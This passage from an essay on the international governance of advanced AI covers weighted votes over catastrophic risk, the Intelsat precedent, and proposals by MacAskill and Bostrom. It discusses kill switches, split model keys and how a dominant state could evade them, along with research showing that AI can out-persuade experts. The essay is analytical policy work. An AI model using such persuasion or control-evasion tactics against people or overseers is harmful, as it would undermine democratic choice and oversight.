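A veto may suit such risks better than a vote, in which enough small benefits could outweigh the danger to everyone's life. However, if each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a veto and an independent 2 per cent chance of using it, the chance of at least one veto would be about 98 per cent. It would be more reasonable to give a veto to any group of countries with, say, a third of the world's people.

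Such a group would still have to consider the people who would die because development stopped. Suppose that stopping delays new medical treatments and so costs 10 million lives. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths, so stopping saves lives on balance. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected deaths fall to 8.3 million and stopping costs more lives than it saves. (This ignores future generations, who would make the case for stopping much stronger.)

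A right to delay has an advantage here that it lacked in the case of the contaminated wells, because people can end a delay if the danger turns out to be small, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction. But every technology carries some tiny risk of disaster, so even a right to delay should apply only above some minimum level of risk.

### Who sets the probabilities

If b is what a person gains from continuing, L is what she loses in a catastrophe and p is the chance of one, then

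expected stake = |b − pL|

Officials must therefore estimate p before they can allocate votes. In the table's example, the result changes when p is about 0.6 per cent. If officials settle on 0.5 per cent, citizens have all the votes and development continues, but if they settle on 0.7 per cent, foreigners have two-thirds of the votes and can stop it. AI researchers' estimates of the risk range from well under 1 per cent to well over 10 per cent, so the choice of estimate could decide both who gets to vote and whether development continues.

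Without full dominance, officials would also have to estimate what rivals would do. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have less to learn from, and that the United States could probably keep its lead. Suppose stopping in America would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, because a Chinese company would carry on. Each person would then have 2 units of safety at stake in the American decision instead of 10. Officials who agreed with Amodei would therefore allocate different numbers of votes from those who agreed with ChinaTalk.

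At present, the people who know most about the risks work for the developers. The British MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, while independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. Australia's proposed evaluators would therefore matter a great deal under a proportional rule, even without votes of their own, because they would help produce the estimates on which everyone's votes depended.

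The MPs want scientists to provide the evidence and ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, because ministers answer to Parliament. This division of work is sensible within one country but much less satisfactory for a risk to everyone on earth, since the ministers of a dominant state would answer only to its citizens.

Equal votes would avoid much of this difficulty. Officials would only have to decide whether the risk was large enough to justify a world vote, for example above one in ten thousand, and they could agree on that even if they disagreed about whether it was 0.5 or 5 per cent. Experts could still publish their estimates, and voters could decide whom to believe. Foreigners would not necessarily vote to stop. In an August 2026 survey reported by The Straits Times, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, while 28 per cent were conflicted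 and 10 per cent were unsure.

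## Whether a dominant state could be bound by weighted votes

The upstream farmers can't make the country building the dam count their votes. Its parliament would have to pass a law giving the farmers votes, and the citizens who elect that parliament want the dam. Foreigners have the same problem with a state dominant in AI, because that state decides whether they get votes and would lose votes by including them.

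Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an extreme case. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can. The first project to build AGI might improve it so quickly that the project could disarm every other military and become, in effect, a world government. It might then hand power back, but "that would be the project's choice". Anyone who wants to bind such a state therefore has to get its agreement before then, and the agreement has to hold after the state no longer needs it.

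### What a leading state needs from others

The United States cannot yet build advanced AI alone, because it depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines TSMC uses. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill think this gives American allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites in the 1960s. But they add that the dependence could end if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to develop AGI.

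A later plan by MacAskill, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), lists other things allies could offer or withhold, including money, researchers and market access. Allies could also threaten to supply China instead. Most of these would matter less as the dominant state's lead grew.

| What others can offer | What would happen as the lead grew |
|---|---|
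| Chips and the machines that make them | Matters less once the state has enough chips or its own factories |
| Researchers | Matters less if AI does most of the research |
| Money, customers and data | Matters less if AI makes the state rich without them |
| A promise not to steal, sabotage or race | Matters until the state can protect itself from all three |
| Consent | Matters for as long as the state's own citizens and officials care about it |

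A state might also commit itself early because it isn't sure of winning. Suppose sole control of advanced AI is worth 100 units to a state, and it gets nothing if a rival wins. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 60 units, so it would do better with an agreement to share control that guaranteed it 70. Its rival could gain too, since neither would have to take the risks of a race. Once the state's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, it can expect 80 units and has a selfish reason to refuse. If it signs and then pulls ahead, breaking the agreement raises its gain from 70 units to 100.

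The best time to make an agreement is while several states still think they might lose the race to dominate AI. Nobody can be sure then which state will need to be bound, so it is easier to agree on fair rules, much as people can agree on fair voting weights when they don't know which side of a river they will live on.

### How Intelsat shared control of satellites

Intelsat is the main precedent in these proposals. In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. It chose an international one, mainly to win support in developing countries during the Cold War. It also needed other countries to accept ground stations on their territory and to reserve radio frequencies.

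The United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. Members provided capital and paid for the service, and their votes depended on how much they were expected to use it. Officials estimated this from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places like Hawaii and Guam.

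The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent beyond the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

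The United States got control at the start in return for a promise to renegotiate. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40 per cent of the votes on the board, however much it used the system. The American company that had managed Intelsat also lost that role. Every member state had one vote in a separate assembly, but the assembly's powers on general policy were mostly limited to making recommendations.

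Under the agreements, a substantive decision of the board now needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three of the governors, whatever their weights. The first rule alone would have let a country with 40 per cent of the votes block any such decision. Because of the second, the United States needed three other governors on its side to block a proposal.

This shows that a leading state can accept weighted votes and later give up its majority. However, Forethought reports that everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans could accept a bad deal because they expected to be stronger when it came up for renegotiation. If a lead in AI grows instead, the leading state will gain by waiting.

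In *Renegotiating the World Order*, whose cases include Intelsat, Lipscy argues that institutions are more willing to change when they face more competition. Dissatisfied members of Intelsat could eventually launch regional satellites or use undersea cables. *Communication Breakdown?* reports that private competition was substantial by the late 1980s, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. People facing a fully dominant state would have no such alternative.

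### Why use and investment are not stakes

In some decisions about satellites, a country's use was a reasonable guide to its stakes, since a country that made many calls cared about prices and reliability. But suppose a rich country sends 100 million minutes of calls by satellite and could move them to a cable at little cost, while an island state sends 100,000 minutes and has no cable. If votes are proportional to use, the rich country gets a thousand times as many votes on whether to close the island's route, although only the islanders would be cut off.

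AI makes the mismatch worse because it can harm people who never use it. A call-centre worker who loses her job to AI may not buy any, while the employer who replaces her buys a great deal. Votes allotted by use would go to the employer, and votes allotted by investment would go to the shareholders. In the earlier automation example, weighting by stake gave such workers nearly half the votes, but Intelsat's rule would give them none for losing their jobs.

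### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill's plan would create an international project with a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He chose them partly because they already share intelligence or make essential parts of the chip supply chain.

| Owner | Share of equity |
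|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founding members | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Only countries can vote, and their votes are weighted by equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing it for anyone to copy, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States could block any of these, and so could any four of the other eight founders.

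The limit on American votes is weaker than it looks. If companies and private investors bought all the remaining 23 per cent, and officials counted only equity that carries votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The only check on it would then be the need for the other founders to agree.

People outside the founding countries would have very little say. Half of the 10 per cent for countries in good standing is divided equally among them, and the other half is divided by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9 per cent, although it has more than a sixth of the world's people. A seat on the board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. Forethought admits that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to have any meaningful international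 control.

*AGI and World Government* adds that widening the project from a coalition of democracies to the whole world would matter much less than avoiding a dictator. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it only about tenfold. This is a good argument about how many moral outlooks influence the project, but it doesn't address the claim of someone among the billions left out whose livelihood depends on the decision.

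The same note proposes fixing each country's voting power, because a country could otherwise seize control by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. Any rule that weights votes by numbers of people faces this danger. But fixed shares can't adjust to each country's stakes in each decision, and Forethought accepts that they could also eventually become very disproportionate to population.

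The plan includes physical safeguards in case the United States breaks its word. Half of the project's data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch for the data centres. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could unlock the model without two-thirds of these countries.

These safeguards are more useful than a promise because they would work even against a government that no longer cared about its reputation. They would work best against a sudden seizure. A government with months to prepare could remove the switches from data centres in its territory, or build new data centres without them. It could also copy the model while the founders had it unlocked for use. Hadshar and MacAskill leave open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage.

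The timing is another weakness, because members could be negotiating the final treaty just when the leading member needed the others least. Like Intelsat, the project would begin with an interim treaty, which members would replace within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

### Buying a say in an AI company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people all over the world buy shares in them. Foreign governments, including those the United States regards as rivals, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares might carry one vote each and others ten or a thousand, and only citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI could buy the shares with more votes. In a preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically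 the status quo", which makes it much easier to adopt than a treaty.

He argues that it would spread influence more widely than an American government project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal influence, while world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

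However, the richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Open investment gives some influence to many more people than an American project would, but if share votes followed wealth, these 83 million people would have almost half of the votes. In an American project with equal influence for all citizens, no group of that size could have more than about 24 per cent, or about half as much.

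Share ownership is also a poor way to represent stakes. The farmers could in principle stop the dam by buying the power company, but they have little money, even though they would lose much of what they have if the dam went ahead. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but replies that they would plausibly have even less under the realistic alternatives, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. That is a fair defence of open investment against a national project, though poor people would depend on others being willing to pay for their votes.

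Shareholders' votes would bind a company rather than a state. The American government could still forbid the company to sell a product abroad, or seize the company. Bostrom's main protection is that rich and powerful people in many countries, including the United States, would own shares and oppose a seizure. He also suggests that a group of countries could hold keys to American data centres, which would stop working unless enough of those countries regularly sent a signal. No single country could then shut the company down, but two-thirds of them might. Both measures are designed to protect investors, so they would do little for foreigners whom investors could profit from harming.

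### Could AI measure the stakes?

Weighted votes need estimates of how much billions of people have at stake, which no panel of officials could collect by hand. Language models might make these estimates much cheaper to collect. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then tried to answer a long social survey as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 85 per cent as accurately as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

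AI can also help people state a shared position. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with more than 5,000 British participants, Tessler and colleagues tested a system that reads the opinions of a small group, drafts a group statement and revises it after criticism. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

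Neither study measured stakes. Predicting that a farmer opposes a dam doesn't tell us whether she would lose 10,000 units or 100, or how her loss compares with a citizen's gain. A model can quantify these only by applying a standard of well-being, and people would still dispute that standard. The people Park and colleagues interviewed also couldn't gain votes by exaggerating.

AI would be more useful for rough estimates, which were enough in the Cambridge housing example. Given thousands of interviews, a model could probably estimate that losing a home matters far more than a slight fall in property values. It would help less in close cases, where people most need an exact figure.

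The dominant state would also be tempted to interfere in close cases. If its own systems estimated the stakes, a small bias could change the result. In the example of releasing a dangerous model, lowering one estimate by a tenth reversed the result, and few people would notice an error of that size. Officials could get estimates from several countries' models and accept a result only if it held under all of them. That is possible while American and Chinese models are similarly capable, but a fully dominant state would have the only systems good enough to check its own.

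### AI that persuades the voters

A dominant state could change people's minds without changing the weights of their votes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

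The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This fits earlier experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), in which AI persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence. Studies disagree about how much it helps to tailor messages to the individual.

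Brighouse and Fleurbaey think a voter without a stake should be free to persuade people with facts. But a speaker can mislead people by stating some facts and leaving out others. An AI could give a farmer fifty accurate facts about compensation and none about how rarely the building country pays it. Requiring accuracy would not prevent this. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7 per cent of a persuasive chatbot's claims scored above the threshold for accuracy.

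Weighted votes make the problem worse in one way, because a persuader can see whom to target. In the dam vote, changing the minds of 451 of the thousand farmers would reverse the result, and a government could hold long conversations with all of them. When stakes are spread widely, it would have to reach many more people, but perhaps not a large proportion. In the example of the dangerous model, about one in twenty people in poorer countries would have to switch sides.

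The experiments don't show that a state could do this in a real campaign. The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger about an issue, whereas a farmer can end the conversation, and her neighbours and her own government will be talking to her too. Much of the effect might cancel out if both sides had equally good AI, but a fully dominant state's opponents would have worse AI.

One partial remedy is to require chatbots to disclose that they are trying to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that this reduces persuasion, though it tested only one model. The results from the coached experts suggest that limiting how fast and how much an AI may write could also help. But someone would have to enforce either rule against the dominant state, which would be running the systems.

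### What governments have accepted

Governments have so far accepted much less than weighted votes. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, give an internal team the power to check that monitoring, hire an outside evaluator and have a board committee oversee the results. They also promised to prevent their models from hacking other people's systems, a promise that would have covered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

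The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will develop the standards at their own regular meetings, so only they have anything like a vote.

On 4 October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The summary does not mention consulting foreign governments.

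In the same month as the accord, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents. Each government can refuse anything the other proposes, and people in other countries have no part in the talks.

The United Nations includes nearly every state but has little power over AI. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others exchange views. Neither can order a state to stop developing or releasing a model. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, and votes are not weighted by population or stakes. The panel could still help by publishing estimates of the risks from AI that don't come from the state or companies creating those risks.
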